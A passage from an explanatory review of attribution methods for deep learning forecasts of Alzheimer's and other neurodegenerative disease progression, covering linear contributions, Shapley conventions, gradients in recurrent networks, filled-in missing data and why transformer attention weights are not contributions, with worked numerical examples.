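# Attribution in deep learning forecasts of neurodegenerative disease: what can be explained, and the case for building it in

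## What the models forecast and what an attribution is

Neurodegenerative diseases kill nerve cells slowly, over years or decades. Alzheimer's disease is the most common, and *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that it accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of dementia cases. People decline at such different rates that a diagnosis alone gives a family little to plan with. This variation also makes drug trials harder, because a trial is unlikely to show that a drug slows decline if most participants would have stayed stable without it. Researchers have therefore trained deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of learned weights, to forecast how an individual will fare. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Progression* (Hancerliogullari Koksalmis,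 Soykan and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and counts interpretability among its persistent problems. A typical network outputs a score or a probability without showing how each measurement affected it. An attribution provides part of this missing information as a number that measures how much one input contributed to one output.

Most of the research concerns Alzheimer's disease. The literatures on Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and Huntington's disease are smaller. *Machine learning-based prediction of longitudinal cognitive decline in early Parkinson's disease* (Almgren, Camacho and colleagues, 2023) combined several types of data to forecast cognitive decline.

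### One patient's record

The models start from a table like the one below, which describes an invented patient with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), measurable cognitive decline that is not yet dementia. Each row is a visit, and a dash marks a test not done at that visit.

| Visit | Age | APOE4 copies | Hippocampal volume (cm³) | Spinal fluid amyloid (pg/mL) | Spinal fluid phosphorylated tau (pg/mL) | Amyloid PET ratio | MMSE | CDR-SB | ADAS-Cog13 |
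|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 72.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 640 | 40 | – | 27 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Month 13 | 73.1 | 1 | 5.8 | – | – | 1.31 | 26 | 2.0 | 18 |
| Month 31 | 74.6 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 25 | 3.0 | 21 |

A biomarker is a measured biological feature that helps to forecast disease. MRI scans give the volumes of brain structures such as the hippocampus, which is central to memory and shrinks early in Alzheimer's. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to show either how the brain uses glucose or where amyloid and tau, the two proteins that accumulate in the disease, have built up. In spinal fluid, amyloid falls in Alzheimer's and phosphorylated tau rises. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk. The other markers become abnormal at very different times. In a chronology assembled by Menezes and colleagues, spinal fluid amyloid may change 20 to 25 years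 before symptoms and glucose use about 10 years before, while measurable global impairment appears only 3 to 5 years before a dementia diagnosis.

The value of biomarker j at visit t is x(t, j), and X is the whole table of values. A forecasting model is a function f that turns the table into a forecast, ŷ = f(X). *Physics-Informed Neural Koopman Machine for Interpretable Longitudinal Personalized Alzheimer's Disease Forecasting* (Hrusanov, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses three visits with 44 features each: one for APOE4, three from spinal fluid, three from PET, 18 from MRI and 19 demographic. Its network therefore turns 132 numbers into three forecast scores for the next visit, and a full attribution would consist of 132 contributions to each score.

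Many models forecast a category instead of a score. They sort people with MCI into converters, who go on to dementia during follow-up, and people who stay stable. The "stable" label is provisional, because it means only that nobody has seen the person convert yet. Karaman, Mormino and Sabuncu (2022), in *Machine learning based multi-modal prediction of future decline toward Alzheimer's disease*, started with 789 people with MCI. By the fifth year, 292 had converted and 127 were still in the MCI group. The other 370 had not converted when last seen but had no fifth-year visit, so their status at five years was unknown.

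Of the three clinical scores in the table, a higher score is better on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) but worse on the Clinical Dementia Rating sum of boxes (CDR-SB) and ADAS-Cog13. The MMSE is a short test marked out of 30. *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) gives averages of 29.1 for cognitively normal people, 27.6 for people with MCI and 23.3 for people with Alzheimer's dementia. The CDR-SB adds up severity ratings in six areas of thinking and daily life, and runs from 0 to 18 (*Challenges of Measuring*, 2024). ADAS-Cog13 is the 13-item cognitive part of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale and runs to 85. A contribution of −2 therefore moves the forecast towards worse cognition on the MMSE but better cognition on ADAS-Cog13. The sizes of contributions also can't be compared directly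 across scales, so *How Do Scores on the ADAS-Cog, MMSE, and CDR-SOB Correspond?* (2015) used data from 1,709 people to match scores on the three.

An attribution describes a model's output whether or not that output is accurate, and the forecasts vary in accuracy. In the TADPOLE competition, 33 teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes existed, so nobody could tune a model to the answers. Marinescu and colleagues then scored the entries on 219 people. The best entries clearly beat the simple baselines at forecasting diagnosis. For ADAS-Cog13, no single entry did significantly better than the best of 100 forecasts made by adding random noise to each person's last known score. That random forecast was off by 4.52 points on average and the best single entry by 4.70, although averaging all the entries reduced the error to 3.75. For conversion, Yu, Mulholland and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal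 AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, found an average AUC of 0.922, which means that a randomly chosen converter outscores a randomly chosen non-converter about 92 per cent of the time. But they rated 40 of their 66 studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

### Where the data come from

Most of these models use data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which has followed volunteers since 2004. According to ADNI's *Sharing Alzheimer’s research data with the world*, the study has followed over 2,500 people in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 studies that Menezes and colleagues reviewed, 160 used ADNI data. Xia, Duffner and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, found that ADNI supplied the training data for more than half of the models they reviewed. ADNI cautions data users that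 its scanning sequences and other measurements differ between phases of the study.

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools records from research centres across the United States, covers far more people but has much less data on each. NACC's *High-Quality Neurological Research Data* lists more than 54,600 participants and 204,000 visits, an average of 3.7 visits each. About 2,200 of those people, or 4 per cent, have spinal fluid results, and 455 have amyloid PET scans.

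Even ADNI is small by the standards of deep learning, and researchers often use only part of it or a smaller cohort of their own. About 40 per cent of the studies that Menezes and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 200 participants. They note that with around 100 participants, an accuracy figure can easily be out by ten percentage points either way.

Visits are also irregular. People miss appointments, come late or drop out, and ADNI has put different groups on different schedules. Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues explain in *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018) that the organisers asked for a separate forecast for every month over five years because they could not know when anyone would next attend.

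Many values are also missing, especially for tests that are expensive or unpleasant. In the TADPOLE training data, cognitive tests were available at 70 per cent of visits, MRI at 62 per cent, spinal fluid at 18.5 per cent, glucose PET at 17 per cent and tau PET at 0.7 per cent. Most networks need a value for every input, so researchers have to fill in the missing ones. Karaman and colleagues used the training-set average for numerical values and the most common value for categories. They then added 50 yes-or-no inputs recording which values were real, bringing the total to 113. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the lack of a spinal fluid sample is itself an input, which can contribute to the forecast and receive part of the attribution.

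### Contributions in a linear model

In a linear model each input has a fixed weight, and attribution is simple arithmetic:

contribution = weight × (value − reference value)

The reference input is whatever the analyst compares the patient with, commonly the average of the cohort. Take a made-up model that forecasts ADAS-Cog13 two years ahead from two biomarkers:

forecast = 39 − 4 × hippocampal volume + 0.2 × phosphorylated tau

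The patient in the table has a hippocampal volume of 6.0 and a tau level of 40 at the first visit, so the forecast is 39 − 24 + 8 = 23. Suppose the cohort averages are 7.0 and 25, which give a forecast of 16. The patient's smaller hippocampus contributes −4 × (6.0 − 7.0) = +4 points and the raised tau contributes 0.2 × (40 − 25) = +3. Together they account for the full 7-point difference between the two forecasts.

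Now change the reference to an average person who already has dementia, with a volume of 5.5 and a tau level of 35.

| Reference input | Forecast at the reference | Contribution of hippocampal volume | Contribution of tau | Forecast for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort average | 16 | +4 | +3 | 23 |
| Average person with dementia | 24 | −2 | +1 | 23 |

The forecast is the same in both rows, but hippocampal volume raises it in the first and lowers it in the second. Both rows are correct, because this patient's hippocampus is small for the cohort but large for someone with dementia. A statement that hippocampal volume "added four points" therefore means little without the reference. Using the patient's own first visit as the reference would measure what has changed since that visit, so APOE4 would contribute zero in every patient, because genes do not change between visits.

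A contribution also differs from a weight. The weight of −4 is the same for every patient, but a patient whose hippocampus matches the reference gets a contribution of zero from it. Nor is a contribution the same as a test's usefulness across a group, which researchers often report under similar names. Karaman and colleagues found that molecular biomarkers improved forecasts more for people with MCI than for cognitively normal people, while hippocampal volume improved them more for cognitively normal people. That finding is about accuracy over many patients and doesn't show how much a biomarker such as tau moved the forecast for any one of them.

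A forecast of conversion is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, so a linear model adds up its contributions in log-odds and then converts the total to a probability. The contributions sum exactly to the forecast only when it is expressed in log-odds.

### Why a nonlinear model has no single answer

Deep networks combine inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot, and the simplest is multiplication. Suppose part of a network multiplies an amyloid index by a tau index, so tau matters more in a patient with high amyloid. If a patient has amyloid 3 and tau 5, and the reference is amyloid 1 and tau 2, the output rises from 1 × 2 = 2 at the reference to 3 × 5 = 15 for the patient. An attribution has to divide this change of 13 between the two biomarkers.

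One way to share it is to move the inputs from the reference to the patient's values one at a time. Moving amyloid first takes the output from 2 to 6, and tau then takes it from 6 to 15. Amyloid gets 4 and tau gets 9. In the opposite order tau takes the output from 2 to 5 and amyloid takes it from 5 to 15, so amyloid gets 10 and tau only 3. The algebra shows where the trouble lies. With a and b for the patient's values and r and s for the reference values,

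ab − rs = s(a − r) + r(b − s) + (a − r)(b − s)

which here is 4 + 3 + 6. The 4 belongs to amyloid and the 3 to tau. The 6 exists only because both differ from the reference, and nothing in the model assigns it to either. Averaging the two orders gives 7 and 6, which is what Shapley values do in general. That is a reasonable convention, but it remains a convention, and a different one would give this patient a different explanation of the same forecast.

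How much this matters depends on how nonlinear the forecasting problem is. Karaman and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear networks and found that the linear one already forecast conversion from MCI to dementia well. The nonlinear networks were useful for the harder problem of forecasting which cognitively normal people would develop MCI. If that result holds up, a model can give exact contributions and may lose little accuracy in forecasting conversion from MCI to dementia, the task most studies concentrate on.

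### Post hoc, explicit, faithful, plausible

Attribution is post hoc when a separate procedure, run on the model after training, produces it. It is explicit when the model computes it while making the forecast, as the linear model did with its +4 and +3. A 2026 review, *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders*, makes a similar distinction and treats attribution in deep learning as necessarily post hoc. Hrusanov and colleagues, however, write that their network "explicitly quantifies temporal and biomarker contributions to each personalized forecast". It does contain a linear step, but that step acts on a compressed vector computed from the biomarkers, so each biomarker's share is harder to work out than in the example above. Explicit attribution can be exact or only partial.

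However an attribution is produced, its faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how well it matches what experts expect. An attribution can have either one without the other. Suppose a network relies on age and the last MMSE score, but an explanation ranks hippocampal volume first. A neurologist would probably accept that explanation, even though it is false. A network with the missing-data inputs described above might rely heavily on the absence of a spinal fluid test. A faithful attribution would show this and would look absurd, but a doctor ought to know it before trusting the forecast.

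Even a perfectly faithful attribution is not evidence of cause. For example, Marinescu and colleagues chose the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, as a forecasting target partly because its growth predicts progression. They note that parts of the ventricles lie close to brain tissue that wastes away early in the disease. Ventricle volume can therefore contribute a great deal to a forecast, but nobody expects shrinking the ventricles to protect a patient's memory. Similarly, a contribution of +3 from tau does not mean that a drug lowering tau to the cohort average would spare the patient three points.

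### How often studies offer explanations

Of the 278 studies from 2016 to early 2026 in the review by Menezes and colleagues, 24 (about one in twelve) used explanation methods, all from 2021 or later. The reviewers identified these studies through terms such as "explainable AI", so they may have missed studies that included a heatmap without using such terms. The absence of earlier examples may therefore partly reflect a change in terminology.

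The methods were almost all post hoc. Seven studies used SHAP, the common software for estimating Shapley values, and six used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single patient. Both were used mostly on models that take tables of biomarkers and test scores. For scans, six studies used Grad-CAM and four used layer-wise relevance propagation, both of which produce heatmaps. Some studies of networks with attention layers also displayed the attention weights as if they were heatmaps. Outside Alzheimer's, *Neurofilament Light Chain (NfL) in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, a 2026 review, illustrates SHAP with a study of 173 people with Parkinson's, though the models in that study had to recognise existing cognitive impairment, which is easier than forecasting it.

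Menezes and colleagues see the growth since 2021 as a sign that the field takes transparency seriously. They also observe that the field has no standard way to evaluate the explanations it produces.

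## Why recurrent networks hide the influence of each visit

A recurrent neural network takes a patient's visits in order and carries forward a summary of them, called the hidden state, which is a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. At each visit, the network combines the previous hidden state with the new record to produce the next hidden state, and a final layer turns the latest one into a forecast. The same weights apply at every visit, so one network can handle patients with two visits or ten, which is convenient for records as irregular as ADNI's. But visit 1 can affect the forecast only through a hidden state that every later visit has changed, so after the last visit nothing in the network corresponds to visit 1 alone.

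### The update equations

Chen (2017), in *MinimalRNN*, proposed one of the simplest versions. It makes three calculations at visit t:

z(t) = tanh(W x(t) + b)

u(t) = σ(U h(t − 1) + V z(t) + c)

h(t) = u(t) × h(t − 1) + (1 − u(t)) × z(t)

Here x(t) is the visit's record, one row of the patient's table. The first line converts it into a vector z(t) of the same length as the hidden state h. The second computes the gate u(t), with σ keeping every entry between 0 and 1. The third takes a weighted average of the old state and z(t), entry by entry, so a gate entry of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of the old value and takes 10 per cent of the new one. Training fixes W, U, V, b and c for all patients, but the gate depends on each patient's own record and history.

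The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is an older and more common design. It keeps the third line but replaces z(t) with a candidate that already contains part of the old state:

candidate = tanh(W x(t) + R (r(t) × h(t − 1)) + b)

The reset gate r(t) controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The matrix R then mixes the entries of that state, so an entry that mostly reflected hippocampal volume after visit 1 can influence every entry after visit 2.

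A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state. Separate gates control how much of the old cell state it keeps, how much new material it adds and how much of the result it passes to the hidden state. The first two gates need not sum to 1, so the cell state can grow from visit to visit and is not an average of old and new.

### Why a visit has no fixed contribution

The effect of a gate is easiest to follow if the hidden state is a single number and each visit supplies a single score x:

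h = u × (old h) + (1 − u) × x

The state h starts at 0. Visit 1 has a score of 2 and a gate of 0, so the state becomes 2. The table shows two possible second visits.

| Score at visit 2 | Gate at visit 2 | Final state | Supplied by visit 1 | Supplied by visit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Visit 1 contributes 1.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, although its data are the same in both. Gates are designed to allow this, because the older record may well deserve less weight if a patient has declined sharply since the first visit. But nobody can then tell how much the first visit contributes without knowing what came after it.

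Even visit 1's shares of 1.6 and 0.4 depend on a choice, because they were calculated with the gate held fixed, although the score at visit 2 helped to set it. Raising that score from 1 to 3 added 2.2 to visit 2's share and took 1.2 from visit 1's. One could subtract the 1.2 from visit 2's share, because visit 2 caused the loss, or leave it subtracted from visit 1's. The model's equations do not determine which to choose, just as they did not determine how to divide the credit when amyloid and tau were multiplied together. In a real network, the gate at visit 2 also depends on the old state, so visit 1 helps to determine how much of its own contribution is kept.

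### What the gradient measures

The gradient of the forecast with respect to a visit is the rate at which the forecast changes when that visit's values change very slightly. For an early visit k and a last visit T, the chain rule gives

∂ŷ/∂x(k) = ∂ŷ/∂h(T) × J(T) × J(T − 1) × … × J(k + 1) × ∂h(k)/∂x(k)

Each J(i) is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how every entry of the state after step i responds to every entry of the state before it. For the minimalRNN, Chen derives

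J(i) = D[u] + D[(h(i − 1) − z(i)) × u × (1 − u)] U

where D[·] puts a vector on the diagonal of a matrix and u is the gate at step i. The first term is the part of the old state that the gate lets through. The second is the old state's influence on the gate itself.

The gradient for an early visit therefore contains one factor for every later step, and a product of many factors tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control. For a simple network without gates, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proves that the product shrinks if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1, and that it can explode only if that eigenvalue is above 1. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps.

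A recurrent network can take many more steps than there are visits. The model in *Predicting Alzheimer's disease progression using deep recurrent neural networks* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2020) updated its hidden state once a month, even in months without a visit. The invented patient in the earlier table had three visits, but the last came at month 31, so 31 updates separate it from the first. If each update multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about 4 per cent would remain. At 0.8, a thousandth would remain, and at 1.1 the gradient would be 19 times its original size.

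Gates reduce the problem but don't remove it. Chen compared untrained networks and found that the ungated one had lost almost all sensitivity to an input 25 steps back. In the GRU, sensitivity to an input 10 steps back had grown in some directions and shrunk in others, while the minimalRNN remained fairly stable. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes the contribution of past states as becoming "either negligible or predominant" as the time span grows.

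Most of this research is about training, because a network whose gradients vanish cannot easily learn to use early visits. The same shrinkage affects any attribution that measures importance by the size of the gradient. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) calls this problem "vanishing saliency" and proposes feeding each step a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which gives early inputs a shorter route to the final state. This requires building and training a different network, so it does not help explain an existing one.

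A tiny gradient for visit 1 may be faithful, because the network may not use that visit. It can also arise when a gate is close to 0 or 1. The effect of a small change in the old state on the gate's value, u, is proportional to u × (1 − u), which is 0.25 when u is 0.5 but less than 0.01 when u is 0.99. A visit that pushed a later gate to 0.99 may have determined how much of the patient's history the network kept, even though a slight change in that visit would barely move the gate.

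The gradient can even have the wrong sign for a large change. Suppose the gate in the two-visit example follows the rule u = 1.1 − 0.3x, which gives 0.8 for a score of 1 and 0.2 for a score of 3. The final state is then 2.2 − 0.7x + 0.3x², and its slope at x = 1 is −0.1. Raising the score at visit 2 from 1 to 3 raises the state by 1, from 1.8 to 2.8, whereas extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of 0.2. Clinical questions are usually about large changes, such as what the forecast would have been had the patient's last visit been normal. Some methods that score visits after training make such comparisons directly.

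### When the network fills in the gaps

The equations need a complete record at every step, and patients rarely have one. The invented patient had phosphorylated tau measured only at month 0, when it was 40. A network running to month 31 still needs a tau value for that month.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of supplying it. Forward filling repeats the last measured value. Linear filling draws a straight line between the measurements on either side of a gap and repeats the last value if there is no later one. Model filling uses the network's own forecast for that month as the input. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, took another approach with GRU-D, a GRU in which old measurements fade towards the average:

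filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

The decay factor γ starts at or below 1 and can fall towards 0 as the time since the last measurement grows. GRU-D learns the rate separately for each variable.

The choice affects the attribution. The table below reuses the linear model from the previous section, in which tau had a weight of 0.2 and a cohort average of 25. The decay factor of 0.4 and the network's forecast of 44 are made up.

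| Method | Tau value used at month 31 | Contribution of "tau at month 31" |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort average | 25 | 0 |
| Forward filling | 40 | +3.0 |
| GRU-D decay | 31 | +1.2 |
| Model filling | 44 | +3.8 |

Nobody measured tau at month 31, but three of the four methods assign it a contribution. With forward filling, the +3.0 belongs to the measurement at month 0. With model filling, the source is harder to trace because the network forecasts tau from everything in the hidden state, including hippocampal volume and test scores. Nguyen and colleagues regard this use of all the features as an advantage, and it did improve accuracy. But the contribution attributed to tau may then come from a memory test two years earlier.

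Filled-in values make up most of the input in a model with monthly steps. Participants in Nguyen and colleagues' data averaged 7.3 visits over 3.6 years, so roughly five out of six monthly records contained no measurements. Even the records from visits were missing many test results.

GRU-D also receives a missingness mask, a set of yes-or-no inputs like those that Karaman and colleagues used. Che and colleagues included it because the pattern of testing carries information. In intensive care records, they found that how often a test was missing correlated with death and diagnosis. The mask enters the equation for the gate, so ordering a test can change how much the network keeps from earlier visits, whatever the result. GRU-D also shrinks the hidden state according to how long each variable has gone unmeasured. The lack of a recent spinal fluid sample can therefore weaken the influence of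 an old MRI scan.

In intensive care, doctors often order a test because they are worried about the patient. In a research cohort, a test may have been done only because the protocol scheduled it, and ADNI's schedules differ between groups of participants. A network trained on such data could use the mask to work out which group someone belongs to. Its forecasts might then fail in an ordinary clinic, where doctors order tests for other reasons.

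### TADPOLE and the minimalRNN

The TADPOLE competition also allowed an early comparison of recurrent networks with other methods, since its 92 sets of forecasts came from a wide range of algorithms. The overall winner, Frog, used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Marinescu and colleagues report that Frog supplemented about 70 features with some 420 summaries of each person's history, such as slopes, minimums and maximums. The best recurrent entry, an LSTM from Nguyen's group, came fifth. Its AUC for diagnosis, averaged over the three diagnostic categories, was 0.897, compared with 0.931 for Frog. Another team's LSTM ranked below a benchmark that repeated each person's last known values.

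Nguyen and colleagues then replaced their LSTM with a minimalRNN because it has fewer parameters and so is less likely to overfit a small dataset. The network received 23 variables, including diagnosis, and learned to forecast all of them for the following month. To forecast further ahead, it repeatedly took its own forecasts as input. The researchers used data from 1,677 ADNI participants, split them 20 times into training, validation and test groups, and forecast the second half of each test participant's visits from the first half. The results below are for model filling, except in the last row, which needs no model.

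| Model | AUC for diagnosis | Average error on ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| minimalRNN | 0.944 | 4.30 |
| LSTM | 0.925 | 4.65 |
| Linear state-space model | 0.926 | 4.38 |
| Last value repeated | 0.867 | 5.07 |

The minimalRNN ranked second out of 63 entries on a later version of the TADPOLE leaderboard, in June 2020. However, its balanced accuracy for diagnosis, which gives each category equal weight, fell from 0.935 in the first year of the forecast to 0.810 in the sixth.

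The linear model in the third row also carries a hidden state from month to month, but it has no gates. With complete data, each visit's contribution to a forecast score is that visit's record multiplied by a fixed set of weights, and the contributions add up exactly. The minimalRNN forecast diagnosis significantly better than the linear model, but their difference of 0.08 points on ADAS-Cog13 was well within chance. For that score, the gates made attribution much harder without clearly improving accuracy.

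Nguyen and colleagues said little about interpretation. They described the hidden state as integrating all the information about a person up to that time, and this integration makes single visits hard to recover. Chen had presented the minimalRNN as more interpretable than its predecessors, arguing that each entry of its hidden state tends to follow particular inputs. Chen's evidence came from the weights of a recommender system and did not include explanations of individual outputs.

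Nguyen and colleagues analysed the inputs only by ablation, replacing one variable at a time with its average and measuring the loss of accuracy. Replacing the diagnosis reduced the AUC from 0.944 to 0.878, replacing CDR-SB reduced it to 0.916, and replacing phosphorylated tau reduced it only to 0.943. These are group averages, so they don't show how much each variable contributed to any one person's forecast. They can also understate a variable's role. Tau was missing from four visits out of five, so there was little real information to remove, and a network that loses one variable can use related ones instead. Replacing ventricle volume raised the error in forecasting it by only 6 per cent. *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) removed all the MRI measurements from a different network, and the same kind of error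 rose by 400 to 600 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much history the network needed. Its AUC was 0.911 with four visits and 0.897 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They point out that the test may have included too few people to detect a real difference. A small change in average accuracy also does not rule out a large effect of early visits on some individual forecasts.

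### Recent comparisons

Recurrent networks no longer lead the field. Zhang and colleagues trained five models on ADNI and tested them on 2,312 people in the United States, Australia and Singapore. The minimalRNN came fourth overall. The best model was a feedforward network given the same kind of summary as Frog: the latest value of each measurement, its recent rate of change, its highest and lowest values, and the time since each. Its AUC for diagnosis was 0.958 in the Singapore cohort and 0.794 in the American one, compared with 0.906 and 0.739 for the minimalRNN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the minimalRNN did worse because it had more gaps to fill and fed its own errors back into later forecasts. Its disadvantage did grow with longer forecasts.

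With these summaries, a contribution would also belong to "lowest MMSE so far" instead of to visit 2. A doctor might find that easier to use, but the feedforward network is still nonlinear, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit among its inputs.

Moghaddami, Schubring and Siadat (2025), in *Transformer Model for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction Using Longitudinal Visit Sequences*, found a more worrying weakness in recurrent networks, which usually failed to predict a change in diagnosis. They forecast the diagnosis at the next visit using the same 23 variables as Nguyen and colleagues. Three recurrent networks (an LSTM, a GRU and a minimalRNN) were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time for people whose diagnosis stayed the same, but only 13 to 22 per cent of the time for converters, whose diagnosis changed. Two transformers, which process all the visits at once,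 were right for 65 and 69 per cent of converters. Training on equal numbers of stable people and converters raised the recurrent networks' accuracy for converters to only 29 to 44 per cent. Differences in training may also have contributed to the gap, since the recurrent networks learned to make a forecast for every month along the way and the transformers learned only the final diagnosis. Even so, the recurrent networks behaved much like a rule that repeats the last diagnosis. A faithful attribution would probably give that diagnosis most of the credit, however many scans and earlier visits the record contained.

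Hrusanov and colleagues likewise report that their network outperforms other deep learning models. Some recurrent networks are designed to make visits easier to separate. RETAIN, for example, uses recurrent networks only to set weights on the visits, and can compute each visit's contribution along with the forecast. Most researchers have instead moved to transformers, which keep the visits separate for longer. Filled-in values are still a problem, though. Moghaddami and colleagues, for example, used a minimalRNN to fill the gaps in their transformers' inputs.

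## Why a transformer's attention weights are not contributions

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each visit instead of combining all visits into one hidden state. Each layer updates these vectors by mixing them, and the attention weights set how much of each vector goes into the mix. A visit's effect on the forecast also depends on what its vector contains, so its attention weight is not its contribution. The weights are easy to mistake for contributions because they lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 and are available with every forecast without extra computation.

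### Self-attention over visits

Let h(j) be the vector for visit j. Before the first layer, it is simply an encoded version of that visit's record and date. The layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query q(j), a key k(j) and a value v(j). To update visit i, the layer compares that visit's query with the key of every visit j:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 across the T visits:

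α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, T))]

With two visits, scores of 2.2 and 0 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The layer adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the total by another learned matrix, W, and adds the result to the old vector:

new h(i) = h(i) + [α(i, 1) v(1) + … + α(i, T) v(T)] W

The h(i) on the right is the residual connection, which carries the visit's existing vector forward. A small feedforward network then transforms each visit's vector separately, and the results go to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes the forecast from one of the vectors or an average of them.

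### A large weight with a small contribution

The query and key determine a visit's weight, while the value determines what the visit adds. Since they come from different matrices, a visit can have a high weight and very little to add. Suppose a model has one attention layer and two visits:

| Visit | Attention weight | Effect of its value at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
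| 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Visit 1 gets 90 per cent of the attention but supplies 31 per cent of the total. If visit 2's value were −2.0 instead of 2.0, its contribution would be −0.20, but its weight would still be 0.1. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a visit raised or lowered the forecast.

Even the contributions of 0.09 and 0.20 depend on holding the weights fixed. If the score of visit 2 rose from 0 to 2.2, both weights would become 0.5, and the contribution of visit 1 would fall from 0.09 to 0.05 even though its record had not changed. Recurrent networks have the same problem with their gates.

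Language models, whose inputs are words instead of visits, provide a real example. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT, a widely used transformer, gives very large weights to the markers that separate passages of text. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and found that these markers contributed little because their vectors were short.

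Direction matters as well as length, because two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore proposed this measure:

contribution = weight × (length of value vector ÷ length of output vector) × cosine of the angle between them

In one language model, attention weights alone explained 45 per cent of the variation in this measure, even after Cunningham and Cirone excluded the first position in the text, which attracts a lot of attention but adds little. Weights and angles together explained 83 per cent. In four language models, they also removed the words that each measure ranked highest and checked how much the predictions worsened. Of the four measures they compared, the new one was best at identifying which words mattered and raw attention weights were worst. However, the new measure describes a word's share of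 one layer's output, not of the final prediction.

### Several heads, several layers and attention rollout

Most transformer layers contain several attention heads, each with its own matrices and weights. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) describes each vector as a running total, to which every layer adds the output of each head and of the feedforward network. A head that gives visit 1 a weight of 0.9 may add much less to this total than another head that gives the same visit 0.2. The transformer that Moghaddami and colleagues built to predict the next diagnosis has 12 layers with four heads each, so it produces at least 48 sets of weights for every patient.

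Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers than in the first. By the second layer, the vector for visit 3 contains information from visits 1 and 2, so a weight of 0.8 on "visit 3" applies to a mixture of all three visits.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original inputs. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, A, and allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix, I:

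Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer back to the first. Take two visits and two layers. In the first layer, visit 1 gives itself a weight of 0.8, and visit 2 gives 0.6 to visit 1. In the second layer, visit 2 gives 0.2 to visit 1. After the mixing step these become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Visit 1 can reach the final vector for visit 2 in two ways:

- It enters visit 2's vector in the first layer and stays there: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
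- It stays in its own vector until the second layer: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Rollout therefore gives visit 1 a share of 0.36, compared with 0.2 in the last layer's raw weights.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. The correlation with this ranking was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they compared both with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

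Attention rollout's largest omission is that it ignores the values. It would therefore treat attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the same way whether visit 2 had an effect of 2.0 or of zero. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it also omits the output matrix, the normalisation steps and the feedforward networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout does not depend on which category is being explained. For a patient with MCI, it would give the same shares to explain "will convert" as to explain "will stay stable".

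Biccari and colleagues also found a problem with rollout in deeper transformers. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to estimate people's age from 72 variables, including blood measurements. As they added layers, accuracy hardly changed, but the rows of the rollout matrix became almost identical, so every variable's final vector seemed to draw on the same mixture of inputs. Rollout and an approximation to SHAP shared some of their top six variables, but their rankings of all 72 agreed only weakly. Biccari and colleagues conclude that rollout is useful for studying how attention spreads through a network but is not a faithful attribution.

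Another option is relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the inputs layer by layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the version for transformers passes through the feedforward networks as well as the attention layers, and keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer. Attention weights are not tied to the size of the output in this way.

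### The dispute over attention as explanation

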